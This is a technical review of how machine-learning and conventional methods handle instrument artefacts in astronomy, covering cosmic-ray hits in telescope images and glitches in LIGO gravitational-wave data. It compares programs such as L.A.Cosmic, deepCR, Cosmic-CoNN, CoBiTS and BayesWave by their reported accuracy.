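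On the noisy digits, Pandya and colleagues also compared their method with MMD, which reached only 68.9% with the ordinary network, about the same as no adaptation. This comparison may be unfair to MMD because they used a single kernel width, where *DeepAdversaries* had combined several, and a badly chosen width can leave MMD with almost nothing to learn from. The result does show how much MMD depends on tuning. The radar rows show a limit of SIDDA. Radar and optical images of the same kind of landscape share few features, and aligning them lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on the optical images by about 5 points and made both networks' stated confidence less reliable on the radar images.

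Adaptation gives the largest gain when a network is trained on simulated galaxies and tested on real ones. In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained on 3,232 simulated galaxies and tested on 6,416 real ones from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Adaptation raised accuracy from 46.8% to 87.3%. However, spirals dominate the test set, and the macro F1 score, which gives each class equal weight, reached only 0.626 out of 1. The network therefore did poorly on at least one of the rarer classes, and Brauer and colleagues name irregular galaxies as one area to improve. The figures also come from the best point in training, so they may be too high.

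*J-PAS* (2026), a paper on classifying stars, galaxies and quasars, reviews work of this kind and concludes that such methods can make models more robust when they move between surveys or from simulations to observations. The evidence is weaker for measurements than for classification. *The Importance of Being Adaptable* (2025) reports negative results for the masses of galaxy clusters. Its networks were trained on one cosmological simulation and tested on another, used in place of real observations. One approach added scatter to the training data, and the other mapped both simulations into a shared latent space. The added scatter did not remove the bias, and the paper concludes that adaptation is inherently harder for regression, where the output is a number, than for classification. A small shift in the latent vectors changes a classifier's labels only for galaxies that cross a decision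 boundary, but it can change every estimated mass.

Astronomers can sometimes remove much of the difference between instruments before giving the data to the network. In *From DES to KiDS*, Thuruthipilly, Lisiecki and colleagues (2026) searched for very faint, diffuse galaxies. They converted the pixel values of one survey into physical units of surface brightness, trained three networks on the result, and applied them without retraining to a second survey converted in the same way. After further cuts and inspection by eye, they had a catalogue of 20,180 galaxies. In an earlier test on a third, deeper survey, the same approach had found 93% of the known galaxies of this type. The conversion works because the difference in units is known exactly, and it would not correct an unknown fault.

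Another option is to train on labelled examples from the new instrument, where they exist. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). From simulations to sky* (2025) describes a search for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them, in which astronomers added real images from the Euclid space telescope to the training data. They left adaptation without labels as a possibility for future work. Their test set contained only 110 lenses, but they expect the telescope's first full data release to supply between 10,000 and 15,000.

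## Telescope images: particle hits on the detector

Averaging many exposures dilutes a cosmic-ray hit, but astronomers often have only one or a few exposures and must then find the hits before measuring anything.

A charged particle frees electrons along its path through the sensor, just as light does. A steep path leaves a spot a few pixels wide, while a shallow one can leave a track nearly 100 pixels long. The telescope's optics spread starlight into a smooth, roughly round patch, but the particle bypasses them, so its mark has sharper edges. These hits are called "cosmic rays", though not all of them come from deep space. According to *deepCR* (Zhang and Bloom, 2019), most hits on the Hubble Space Telescope come from particles trapped in the Earth's radiation belt. On the ground, most come from muons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, and some from radioactive traces in the instrument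 itself.

### Comparing exposures

The simplest remedy is to photograph the same field at least three times and take the median value at each pixel. Particles rarely hit the same pixel in more than one exposure, so the median removes most hits. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), which describes the image processing for the Euclid space telescope's visible-light camera, reports that hits cover about 1.6% of the pixels in a normal exposure. If hits in different exposures are independent, the chance that a pixel is hit in at least two of three exposures is 3 × 0.016² × 0.984 + 0.016³, or about 0.08%. On one of the camera's sensors, which has 16.9 million pixels, the median would leave about 13,000 bad pixels, compared with 270,000 in a single exposure.

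Van Dokkum describes this method's limits in *Cosmic-Ray Rejection by Laplacian Edge Detection* (2001). The target may move or change in brightness between exposures. The atmosphere may blur one exposure more than the next, and the telescope may shift by a fraction of a pixel, so that even a steady star looks different each time. Sometimes there is no second exposure. The planned China Space Station Survey Telescope (CSST) will pass each detector over a given patch of sky only once. Other detectors will revisit the patch, but in *Cosmic Ray Detection and Rejection for CSST* (2025), Yu, Ma and colleagues consider those visits too few and too far apart for median stacking.

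### L.A.Cosmic

Van Dokkum's program for single exposures, L.A.Cosmic, looks for sharp edges. It works in four steps:

1. It subtracts from each pixel the average of its four neighbours. Smooth sky gives a value near zero, and the edge of a hit gives a large positive one. (The program first splits each pixel into four, so that neighbouring hit pixels don't cancel each other, and later restores the original size.)
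2. It divides the result by the noise expected at that pixel and keeps the pixels above a threshold.
3. It checks for symmetry. Median filters produce a second image in which small round objects remain visible and most hits nearly vanish. A pixel counts as a hit only if the ratio of the edge image to this second image exceeds a contrast limit.
4. It applies a lower threshold to the neighbours of each hit, replaces the flagged pixels with the median of the good pixels around them, and starts again. The repetition is necessary because a pixel deep inside a large hit has no edge until the program has removed the outer layers.

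In one of van Dokkum's simulations, the ratio in step 3 was 21 for a hit and 1.8 for a star so sharp that the pixels barely resolved it. The default limit of 2 falls between these values, but one of Hubble's cameras needs a limit of about 5 because stars cover so few of its pixels.

The best limit varies a lot between instruments. Zhang and Bloom used 2, 3.5 and 5 for three kinds of field seen by a single Hubble camera. *Cosmic-CoNN* (Xu, McCully and colleagues, 2021) used 2 for the larger telescopes of Las Cumbres Observatory, a global robotic network, and 0.5 for the smallest. The Euclid team settled on 20. Their first images from orbit contained many "fat" hits that the program flagged only in part, because the hits did not look as the team had expected before launch. The team retuned the program on simulated images containing real hits from dark exposures. With the chosen settings, it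 found 78.3% of the hits and wrongly flagged 0.03% of the clean pixels. It also flagged the centres of 1.1% of the brighter stars, an error the team had specifically tried to keep low.

In *Evaluation of cosmic ray rejection algorithms on single-shot exposures*, Farage and Pimbblet (2005) judged that L.A.Cosmic produced the best cleaned images of the programs they tested, but that it was slow. Rhea, van Dokkum and colleagues (2026), who present a faster version in *dfcosmic*, say that L.A.Cosmic is still the most widely used method.

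### deepCR

Zhang and Bloom replaced the fixed edge filter with filters that a network learns from examples. Their system, deepCR, has two networks. The first estimates the probability that each pixel is part of a hit. The user picks a threshold, and the pixels above it form a mask. The program sets the masked pixels to zero and passes the image and mask to the second network, which fills in the missing values.

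Both networks are versions of U-Net, a design from medical imaging. One half shrinks the image step by step to capture its larger structures, and the other half restores it to full size. Direct links between the halves preserve the exact positions of edges.

The training images all came from the Wide Field Channel of Hubble's Advanced Camera for Surveys and used a single filter. They showed sparse fields of distant galaxies, dense star clusters, and nearby galaxies with visible individual stars. Each field had three to six exposures, so Zhang and Bloom could label the hits by comparing each exposure with the median of that field's exposures. They cut the images into 256 × 256 pixel tiles and used 8,190 for training and validation and 3,360 from other fields for testing.

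The inpainting network needed a different kind of label, because nobody knows exactly what a struck pixel would have recorded without the hit. Zhang and Bloom took the shapes of hits from other images, laid them over clean pixels, and trained the network to predict the hidden values.

The table shows the share of hit pixels each method found when it wrongly flagged 0.05% of clean pixels. The last two columns give the share after widening each mask by one pixel in every direction.

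| Field | deepCR | L.A.Cosmic | deepCR, widened | L.A.Cosmic, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxies | 88.5% | 57.3% | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| Star clusters | 93.3% | 58.3% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Nearby galaxies | 75.2% | 33.8% | 88.8% | 67.9% |

Most of deepCR's lead in the first two rows comes from the faint outskirts of hits. The labels included these outskirts, and deepCR could learn the labelling habits of the software that made them, while L.A.Cosmic could not. Zhang and Bloom added the widened masks for this reason, and the lead in sparse fields then shrank from 31 points to 3. In crowded images of nearby galaxies it was still 21 points, which is good evidence that the network is better at telling stars from hits. (They did not recount the false flags after widening, so the true error rates in the last two columns are higher than 0.05%.)

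deepCR's inpainting had a mean squared error 9 to 46 times smaller than that of a median fill like the one in L.A.Cosmic. Zhang and Bloom still warned against using the inpainted pixels directly for quantitative science until someone had tested how they affect measured brightness.

They also expected the network to need new training data for a different instrument. A preliminary test with another filter on the same camera went well, but moving to other telescopes was harder.

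### Cosmic-CoNN and the move to other telescopes

Xu and colleagues wanted one network for many ground-based telescopes. They assembled more than 4,500 images from 23 Las Cumbres telescopes of three sizes, again using repeated exposures to label the hits. In images taken from the ground, only about one pixel in 10,000 belongs to a hit, so a 256 × 256-pixel square would contain six or seven such pixels on average, and many squares would contain none.

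The rarity also distorts training. A standard loss function adds up the error over all pixels, so at the start the clean pixels contributed about 6,300 times as much as the hit pixels. Xu and colleagues reduced the weight of empty sky. Let Y be 1 for a hit pixel and 0 for a clean one, and let P be the network's probability of a hit. The loss for each pixel is

L = −Y log P − M (1 − Y) log(1 − P)

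The weight M comes from the median image. It is close to 1 on stars and galaxies and takes a lower value, α, on empty sky. Early in training α is near zero, so the network mainly learns to tell hits from stars. The value of α then rises steadily to 1, which turns the formula back into the standard loss. The weighting cut the initial imbalance from 6,300 to about 300. Training also used larger squares, of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and group normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values separately for each image instead of across a batch.

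They report recall, the share of hit pixels that the network finds, and precision, the share of flagged pixels that are hits. They tested the network on unfamiliar telescopes using 98 images from the two Gemini telescopes, some at full resolution and some binned, with each 2 × 2 block of pixels combined into one. In *Cosmic Ray Rejection with Attention Augmented Deep Learning*, Bhavanam, Channappayya and colleagues (2022) later tried the same network on the Dark Energy Camera (DECam) in Chile. They also trained a network of the same design on DECam images and tested it on Las Cumbres images.

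| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Precision at 95% recall | Recall with 0.01% of clean pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepCR | Las Cumbres | Las Cumbres | 89.46% | 99.65% |
| deepCR | Las Cumbres | Gemini, full resolution | 76.27% | 85.49% |
| deepCR | Las Cumbres | Gemini, binned | 81.87% | 87.58% |
| Cosmic-CoNN | Las Cumbres | Las Cumbres | 93.70% | 99.91% |
| Cosmic-CoNN | Las Cumbres | Gemini, full resolution | 92.03% | 96.40% |
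| Cosmic-CoNN | Las Cumbres | Gemini, binned | 96.69% | 97.60% |
| Cosmic-CoNN | Las Cumbres | DECam | 96.60% | 94.41% |
| Cosmic-CoNN | DECam | DECam | 98.92% | 97.57% |
| Cosmic-CoNN | DECam | Las Cumbres, 0.4 m | 31.23% | 46.73% |
| Cosmic-CoNN | DECam | Las Cumbres, 1 m | 63.02% | 83.64% |
| Cosmic-CoNN | DECam | Las Cumbres, 2 m | 68.51% | 80.85% |

The network trained on Las Cumbres images transferred well, but the same design trained on DECam images did not. The DECam training images all came from one camera and had the same 90-second exposure time, and their hits were copied from dark exposures and pasted onto cleaned images. On the 1-metre images, a version of L.A.Cosmic with suitable settings found 95.32% of hit pixels, far more than the DECam-trained network found at the same rate of false flags. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the new design.

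The new loss function apparently did little to improve transfer. When Xu and colleagues added it alone to deepCR, precision rose from 89.19% to 92.98% on Las Cumbres images but fell slightly on both Gemini sets. Combining the larger squares with group normalisation raised precision on all three sets.

### Rarity and precision

Let π be the share of pixels that belong to hits, r the recall and q the share of clean pixels wrongly flagged. Then

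precision = rπ / [rπ + q(1 − π)]

Cosmic-CoNN detects 99.91% of the pixels hit by particles and wrongly flags 0.01% of clean pixels. The table applies these two rates to sets of 10 million pixels in which different shares were hit.

| Share of hit pixels | Hit pixels found | Clean pixels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (ground) | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,991 | 999 | 91% |
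| 1.6% (Euclid) | 159,856 | 984 | 99.4% |

Half the flags on a ground-based image would be wrong. To reach its 93.70% precision at 95% recall, the network needs a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only about 64 of the 10 million pixels.

Xu and colleagues compared telescopes by precision because they consider it less sensitive to the rate of hits. This is true if most false flags lie along the borders of real hits, because such flags increase with the number of hits. But if most fall on stars and noise, their number stays the same as hits increase, so precision rises. The network's precision was 3 points higher on the binned Gemini images than on Las Cumbres images, but its recall at a fixed rate of false flags was 2 points lower. More frequent hits in the Gemini images could explain both results, so the higher precision is not good evidence that the network worked better there.

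### Missed hits and damaged stars

A missed particle hit can be mistaken for an astronomical object. The risk is greatest in searches for new sources, where software subtracts an old image from a new one and reports whatever remains. *The Gravitational-wave Optical Transient Observer (GOTO) data pipeline and workflow* (2026) describes one such search, where hits can appear as false detections and add to the work of finding real events. GOTO's software searches for hits and masks them repeatedly until it finds no new ones. For Rubin's early data, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* reports that the team labelled more than 11,000 detections from subtracted images by hand and found that bright stars, rather than particle hits, were the dominant source of artifacts.

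Cosmic-ray hits can end up in a list of stars even after software has flagged them. McCracken, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)*, selected star-like objects in 98 exposures by size and brightness and looked for them in the Gaia satellite's star catalogue. They found no match for 16% of the objects, most of which were cosmic-ray hits. The Euclid software had flagged these hits correctly, but the selection did not use the flags. Training a classifier on such a list would teach it that hits are stars.

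The hit detector deepCR has supported at least one discovery. Astronomers had found a candidate for the star that produced an unusual supernova, but its bright pixel in an old image might have been a particle hit. Xu and colleagues report that deepCR's score for that pixel helped rule out a hit with more than 3σ confidence.

The opposite error is to mistake part of a real star for a hit. Rhea and colleagues found that a popular rewrite of L.A.Cosmic can do this at the centres of very bright stars, because it uses a faster median filter by default. They warn that incorrect masks in stars can seriously distort brightness measurements. Xu and colleagues expect Cosmic-CoNN to miss hits that overlap stars or galaxies, because they left those pixels, 1.21% of all hit pixels, out of its training labels. These hits affect a star's measured brightness most directly.

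Yu and colleagues focused on these overlapping hits. They retrained deepCR's mask network for each of CSST's 18 imaging detectors, using simulated images because the telescope is not yet in orbit. They also trained a new inpainting network on small cut-outs of stars and galaxies with added hits, weighting the struck pixels five times as heavily as the others in the loss. For empty sky they used a median filter, which is fast and works well there.

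In one test, particle hits were placed on and around a faint star. A hit at the star's centre made it look too bright by 0.55 magnitudes, or about 66%. Median filtering overcorrected, leaving only about 17% of the true brightness. With the new network, the average error was 0.03 magnitudes, but the scatter was 0.37, so the measured brightness of a single star could easily be wrong by 40%. This kind of inpainting is useful for statistics on many stars but much less useful for measuring a single star.

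In 900 complete simulated images, hits affected about 2.5% of the stars and 4.1% of the galaxies. The team then counted how many real sources the software detected after each treatment:

| Treatment | Stars | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Hits ignored | 19,563 | 172,979 |
| Hits masked | 14,635 | 166,406 |
| Hits inpainted | 18,784 | 186,907 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that inpainting yielded 13.6% more sources in total than masking. Compared with ignoring the hits, it yielded about 7% more sources but slightly fewer stars. Masking did worst because the software left out the masked pixels and their light. A program that fitted the known shape of a star to the remaining pixels might lose fewer sources. Yu and colleagues trained and tested the networks on images from the same simulator, and Euclid's experience with "fat" hits suggests that real hits may look different. They plan to retrain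 on real images after launch.

Euclid's first full data release, in November 2026, still relies on L.A.Cosmic, followed by a second pass that compares each exposure with the combined image. Neither pass can recover an exposure taken during a strong solar storm, when particles cover much of the sensor. If the software flags more than 5% of the pixels in a quarter of a sensor, it marks the whole quarter as unreliable. McCracken and colleagues report that excessive hits from solar activity were the most common reason for rejecting an image.

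## Gravitational-wave data: short bursts of instrumental noise

Sharp edges usually distinguish a particle hit from a star. In gravitational-wave data, some faults have nearly the same shape as the signal.

A gravitational wave stretches and squeezes space as it passes. The two LIGO observatories, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, send laser light along two perpendicular arms 4 kilometres long and compare the light that returns. This gives a time series of the strain, which is the difference between the arms' lengths as a fraction of their length. Two merging black holes typically produce a strain of about 10⁻²¹, which changes an arm's length by a few billionths of a billionth of a metre. Very small disturbances in the ground, the optics or the electronics therefore show up in the data.

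A glitch is a short burst of instrumental noise. Lecoeuche, McIver and colleagues (2026), in *Coalescing Compact Binary Parameter Estimation with Gravitational Waves*, give rates for the first part of LIGO's fourth observing run. Hanford had 77 glitches an hour and Livingston had 54, while confident signals arrived about once every three days. Of the candidate signals, 29% overlapped a glitch or had one nearby in at least one detector.

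Some glitches have known causes. Thunder shakes the Livingston detector, and ground motion moves surfaces that scatter stray laser light back into the beam. Many others remain unexplained, so researchers classify them by their appearance in a spectrogram, a plot of signal power against time and frequency. The Gravity Spy project does this with a neural network and volunteers. Its classes include the "blip", a burst of about 10 milliseconds, and the similar "Tomte".

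### The glitch on GW170817

In August 2017, LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded GW170817, the first merger of two neutron stars observed in gravitational waves. About 1.1 seconds before the merger, a disturbance in the control system of LIGO's Livingston detector overloaded a digital-to-analogue converter. The overload lasted less than 5 milliseconds, and its origin is unknown. The signal was stronger at Livingston than at LIGO's other detector, Hanford, but because of the glitch the automatic searches registered it only at Hanford. Analysts then found it in the Livingston data by eye.

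*Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817* (Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues, 2018) describes how analysts removed the glitch. They first used gating, setting 0.2 seconds of data to zero with a smooth transition on each side. This was quick, and the resulting sky map helped astronomers find the light from the merger. But gating deletes any signal inside the gap. In a test on a simulated signal, it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by about 7%.

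Days later, the analysts replaced the gated data with data cleaned by a program called BayesWave, which builds the glitch from wavelets. A wavelet here is a short oscillation that fades in and out:

g(t) = A exp[−(t − t₀)² / τ²] cos[2πf₀(t − t₀) + φ]

The five adjustable numbers for each wavelet are its amplitude A, central time t₀, duration τ, frequency f₀ and phase φ. The program separates signals from glitches by comparing detectors. A gravitational wave reaches all of them, so one set of wavelets can describe it in every detector, with four extra numbers for its direction and polarisation. Glitches at different sites are unrelated, so each detector needs its own set. With ten wavelets and two detectors, the shared description has 54 parameters and the separate one has 100. If both fit equally well, Bayesian inference gives the simpler one a higher probability. The program subtracts only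 the part of the data that doesn't fit a shared signal.

The glitch in the GW170817 data was easy to separate from the signal because the signal stayed in the detectors' frequency range for about 100 seconds. Wavelets with many cycles fit such a long signal, and those with few cycles fit the glitch. Pankow and colleagues warn that signals from heavy black holes would be harder to separate from a similar glitch.

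### Why heavy black holes resemble glitches

As two objects spiral together, the frequency of their gravitational waves rises until they merge. The rise depends mainly on the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses m₁ and m₂:

ℳ = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

The time a binary takes to merge after reaching a given frequency is roughly proportional to ℳ^(−5/3), where ℳ is its chirp mass. The chirp mass of GW170817 was about 1.2 solar masses. A pair of black holes with a chirp mass of 30 solar masses would spend about 1/200 as long above the same frequency, or less than half a second. GW190521, a merger of black holes of about 85 and 66 solar masses, lasted roughly a tenth of a second in the detectors. Only a few cycles of such a signal are visible, so a blip can look much like it.

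### Learned searches on simulated and real noise

Standard searches use matched filtering, which slides a predicted waveform, or template, along the data and measures how well the two agree, giving less weight to frequencies where the detector is noisy. The search repeats this for a large bank of templates. Matched filtering is the best linear method in steady Gaussian noise, but a loud glitch can also produce a high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

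Searches therefore check whether a candidate has its power at the right frequencies. They divide the template into bands that should contribute equally and compute a mismatch χ², scaled to be about 1 for a real signal. If it exceeds 1, they lower the SNR ρ to

ρ̂ = ρ / [(1 + (χ²)³) / 2]^(1/6)

A glitch with an SNR of 20 and a χ² of 10 has a reweighted SNR of 7.1, below a typical detection threshold of 8. Searches also check that arrival times and signal strengths are consistent across detectors.

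*MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka et al., 2022) describes the first challenge to compare machine-learning searches with established ones on the same data. Six teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on month-long recordings containing simulated black-hole mergers. Four used neural networks. The other two were PyCBC, which uses matched filtering, and cWB, which looks for excess power common to both detectors without using templates.

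The challenge had four datasets. The third and fourth had signals from the same distribution and differed only in the noise, which was simulated Gaussian noise in the third and real LIGO noise in the fourth. The score was the sensitive distance, roughly how far away a search can find mergers at a given rate of false alarms. The table gives this distance in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years) at one false alarm per month.

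| Search | Type | Simulated noise | Real noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | Matched filtering | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB | Excess power | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| TPI FSU Jena | Neural network | 1,488 | 0 |
| Virgo-AUTh | Neural network | 1,241 | 1,092 |
| CNN-Coinc | Neural network | 402 | 0 |
| MFCNN | Neural network | 356 | 650 |

On simulated noise, the best network reached 94% of the distance at which PyCBC can detect mergers, and 95% on the simplest dataset. On real noise, the best network reached about 70%. The number of detectable mergers grows with the volume searched, so a search with 70% of the distance would find only about a third as many.

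The Jena network ranked first among the learned searches on simulated noise but detected nothing on real noise at this false-alarm rate, although its training data included real noise. Even with 100 false alarms allowed per month, it reached only 258 megaparsecs. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that its fairly simple design could not represent glitches, whereas the 54-layer Virgo-AUTh network could. But the Virgo-AUTh network also had an input layer that adjusts to changing noise, so depth may not explain the difference.

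With only a month of data, the result at one false alarm per month depends on the one or two highest-scoring false alarms, so the last column is rather uncertain. The trend is more convincing, with Virgo-AUTh reaching 93% of PyCBC's distance at 100 false alarms per month, 87% at ten and about 70% at one. Most glitches did little harm, but a few scored as high as real signals. The network was weakest at the lowest false-alarm rate, and public alerts need a rate of about one per month or lower.

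It was much faster, though, processing a month of data in about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, while PyCBC would have needed about 43 hours on 16 processor cores. The challenge covered only about 1% of the templates in a full search and included none of the long signals that take the most computing time with matched filtering.

### CoBiTS: one detector at a time

Comparing data from different detectors is a strong defence against glitches, but sometimes only one detector is running. *CoBiTS* (VanDyke, Wu and Bose, 2025) presents a network trained for this situation. The network takes five seconds of strain and returns one score for a black-hole signal and another for a glitch, so it can report both at once. Its convolutional layers pick out short features such as blips, while its attention layers compare distant parts of the recording, which helps with scattered light that lasts for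 seconds.

The training data combined real Hanford noise with simulated mergers that had total masses of 50 to 120 solar masses. About 15,000 segments contained quiet noise and 8,800 contained glitches. Another 9,820 had a signal in quiet noise, and the same number had a signal together with a glitch. The glitches were blips and scattered light that Gravity Spy had classified with at least 90% confidence. The team recombined signals and noise for each pass through the data to keep the network from memorising particular pairs.

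In use, the five-second window slides along the recording. A real signal keeps the score high as long as it is in the window, whereas a noise fluctuation usually produces an isolated spike, which a moving average suppresses.

The test set had 1,000 segments of each of the four kinds, with signals placed directly on top of glitches. CoBiTS performed almost as well as matched filtering with the χ² check in quiet noise, and much better when a blip overlapped the signal. It also beat a ResNet in every case. In the mock data challenge, by contrast, matched filtering handled real noise better than any network, but the tasks differ. CoBiTS is meant to check candidates that another search has already found, and its test contained only the two kinds of glitch it had seen in training.

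The test was also too small to show whether CoBiTS could search on its own. It included 2,000 segments without a signal, so it can't measure false-alarm probabilities much below one in 2,000, while one false alarm per month corresponds to about one in 500,000 five-second windows. The simulated waveforms in the test had appeared in training too, though with different noise, distances and sky positions.

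VanDyke and colleagues also tested the network, CoBiTS, on a few real events. GW190701 overlapped scattered light at Livingston, and CoBiTS recognised both the signal and the glitch although it had been trained only on Hanford data. It also identified GW200225, whose total mass of 33.5 solar masses was well below the training range. It failed to recognise an "extremely loud" glitch as a glitch but gave it a low signal score, so it would not have raised a false alarm. These results are encouraging, but there are too few examples to estimate the error rate reliably.

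### Confident errors in the chirp mass

After a detection, analysts estimate the masses, spins, distance and sky position of the source. A glitch can distort these estimates even when the detection is certain.

Iwanaga, Matsuyama and Itoh (2025), in *Enhancing the reliability of machine learning for gravitational wave parameter estimation*, trained an attention-based image network on simulated signals in steady Gaussian noise to estimate the chirp mass from spectrograms. They then simulated an event like GW150914, the first gravitational-wave detection, and added one 40-hertz wavelet about half a second before the merger.

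| Peak height of glitch, relative to signal | Estimated chirp mass (solar masses) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No glitch | 27.6 | 26.6–28.4 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 29.4–31.3 |
| 0.8 | 32.6 | 31.2–33.2 |
| 1.0 | 33.3 | 32.0–34.0 |

The estimate rose by 5.7 solar masses, but the interval widened only from 1.8 to 2.0. Even with the weakest glitch, the interval excluded the glitch-free estimate.

To compute the interval, the team took the network's estimate, simulated 1,000 events with that chirp mass in fresh Gaussian noise, and measured how much the network's errors varied. The interval therefore shows how far random noise scatters the estimates, but it does not indicate when a glitch has biased them. A glitch that shifts all the estimates in the same direction adds almost nothing to the scatter, and no step checks whether the original recording looked like Gaussian noise. In the terms of the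 first section, the interval includes the statistical uncertainty but not the systematic uncertainty.

Conventional Bayesian methods have the same weakness. They subtract a predicted signal from the data and ask how probable the remainder would be as Gaussian noise. Let the true signal be h(θ₀), where θ₀ is the true value of the parameter, and let the data also contain noise n and a glitch g. Write h′ for the rate at which the signal changes with the parameter, and ⟨a, b⟩ for a product of two time series that gives less weight to noisy frequencies. For small errors, the likelihood is a bell curve with

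centre = θ₀ + ⟨h′, n⟩ / ⟨h′, h′⟩ + ⟨h′, g⟩ / ⟨h′, h′⟩

standard deviation = 1 / √⟨h′, h′⟩

The glitch appears in the first line but not in the second, so it shifts the curve without widening it. In standard deviations, the shift can be as large as the glitch's SNR, √⟨g, g⟩, if the glitch has exactly the same shape as the change in the signal when the parameter varies. The shift is zero if the inner product of the two is zero.

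When Pankow and colleagues left real glitches in the data, the errors were far too large for this approximation. In one test, they simulated a neutron star of 1.68 solar masses. The standard analysis estimated its mass at 38.71, with a 90% interval from 38.66 to 38.79. After they subtracted the glitch, the estimate was 1.62, with a wider interval, from 1.40 to 1.88, that included the true mass.

Lecoeuche and colleagues studied this more systematically with conventional software. They placed simulated black-hole signals at many positions around nine real Livingston glitches, choosing weak signals from directions in which Livingston was most sensitive. In the worst cases, the estimated chirp mass was wrong by about 100 solar masses. Of the estimates they flagged as significantly biased, 63.8% had an unusually narrow spread and only 8.7% had an unusually wide one. Either was enough for a flag,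 so the definition partly explains the 63.8% but doesn't by itself explain why narrow spreads were so much more common than wide ones.

For blips, the estimated merger time showed one way this happens. The analysis allowed the merger to lie anywhere within 0.1 seconds of its true time. Once a blip entered that window, the estimate often jumped to the blip and followed it across, because the software was fitting the glitch and treating the real signal as noise.

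Glitches are less likely to bias results when they are further in time from the signal. Glitch power fell within the 0.2-second window in about 98% of the cases where the error was too large for its stated uncertainty. *Glitches far from transient gravitational-wave events do not bias inference* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with simulated data, so analysts can leave many nearby glitches in the data.

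Iwanaga and colleagues suggest using their network's attention maps as a warning that a glitch may be distorting an estimate. The maps show which parts of a spectrogram most influence the estimate. In a test with one simulated event and one glitch position, the network gave more weight to that position as the glitch grew stronger, and the error increased. They did not set a threshold for the warning or count false warnings.

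### Discard or down-weight

The simplest remedy is to identify glitches and discard the affected data or candidates. Gating, which removes the data around a glitch, requires knowing only when the glitch occurred, not its shape. For GW170817, it removed a small part of a 100-second signal, but a gap of the same length would remove all of the much shorter GW190521. Discarding every candidate near a glitch would remove up to 29% of candidates, and GW170817 would have been one of them.

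A milder version lowers the rank of suspicious candidates. *Sample-efficient non-Gaussian noise reduction in gravitational wave data via learnable wavelets* (Pimpalkar, Wadekar and colleagues, 2026) introduces WaveletNet, a network that exploits the tendency of glitches to occur in clusters. Most searches evaluate a candidate using about 0.1 seconds of data on either side. WaveletNet uses 15 seconds on either side, applies six wavelets between 15 and 60 hertz, and adds a score to the search's own ranking. For pairs of heavy black holes with unequal masses, this increased the volume searched by up to about 15%, equivalent to about 5% in distance.

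WaveletNet is built on the assumption that the troublesome glitches look like wavelets. It therefore has few shapes to learn and needs fewer training examples than a general network. However, it also ranks real signals lower when they fall in noisy stretches of data, and better ranking does not correct the mass estimate of a signal that overlaps a glitch.

### Subtract the glitch

Subtraction keeps the signal but requires a good model of the glitch. BayesWave models the glitch as a sum of wavelets, which is flexible but uses no information about what real glitches look like. Another program, gwsubtract, requires an auxiliary sensor to have recorded the same disturbance and removes the part of the strain that matches that recording.

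*Automated identification and subtraction of gravitational-wave glitches using boundary refinement* (Chowdhury, 2026) focuses on finding where a glitch starts and ends, so that subtraction removes as little else as possible. Its fastest method flags samples at least ten standard deviations above the typical level. The program then fits the glitch with a smooth curve made of joined segments (a spline) and filters it with wavelets. When Chowdhury added a simulated signal to four glitches, this combination preserved 95% to 97% of the signal's SNR, compared with about 64% for wavelet filtering alone.

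The approach assumes that a glitch is short, covers many frequencies, and stands out clearly from the background. Chowdhury tested it on five glitches, none of them caused by scattered light. On the GW170817 glitch, some low-frequency power remained because a wider boundary would have removed more of the signal.

*Inferring the spins of merging black holes* (2025) found that subtracting a single best estimate of a glitch can leave a residual with an SNR of 3 or more. By the formula above, an SNR of 3 could shift a parameter by up to three standard deviations. The later analysis assumes the subtraction was perfect, so its interval leaves out this error too.

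### Infer signal and glitch together

Joint inference models the data as the sum of a signal, a glitch and Gaussian noise, and estimates the signal and glitch parameters together instead of fixing the glitch in advance. If a feature could have come from either the signal or the glitch, the intervals for the signal parameters can widen to reflect that uncertainty.

Malz and Veitch (2025), in *Joint inference for gravitational wave signals and glitches*, trained their glitch model on 1,785 blips from the Gravity Spy collection. They reduced each blip to 12 numbers and used a generative network called a normalising flow to learn which combinations of these numbers occur in real blips. They then fit the data using only glitches that are plausible according to the network, with an adjustable time and size.

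Researchers added simulated signals to real blips, a class of short glitch, using 25 from each of two observing runs. Modelling the glitch reduced the average error for some parameters from about 15 standard deviations or more to about 1, which is what random noise alone would produce. The method assumes that a new glitch belongs to the class the network has learned. On Tomtes, a different class, the blip model still reduced the error from as much as 5 standard deviations to about 1. In most of these cases, however, a statistical comparison did not favour including the model, so an analyst who relied on it would have left the glitch in.

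*Joint inference for gravitational-wave signal and noise glitch* (Cheung, Udall and colleagues, 2026) offers a choice of three glitch models. The first follows the physics of scattered light and assumes the scattering surface swings back and forth regularly. The second is a sum of wavelets, and the third uses chirplets, which are wavelets whose frequency changes with time. The program also estimates how many components the glitch model needs.

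In a test with a simulated chirplet glitch, including the glitch model made the 90% interval 25% wider for the chirp mass and 550% wider for the tilt of the orbit. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty better because the analysis now allows for a glitch. The test favoured the method, since the simulated glitch had exactly the form used in the model.

Modeling scattered light typically adds 50% or less to the computing time of a normal run. But models that use wavelets or chirplets take one to five days on 16 processor cores, which is too slow for an alert that tells telescopes where to look.

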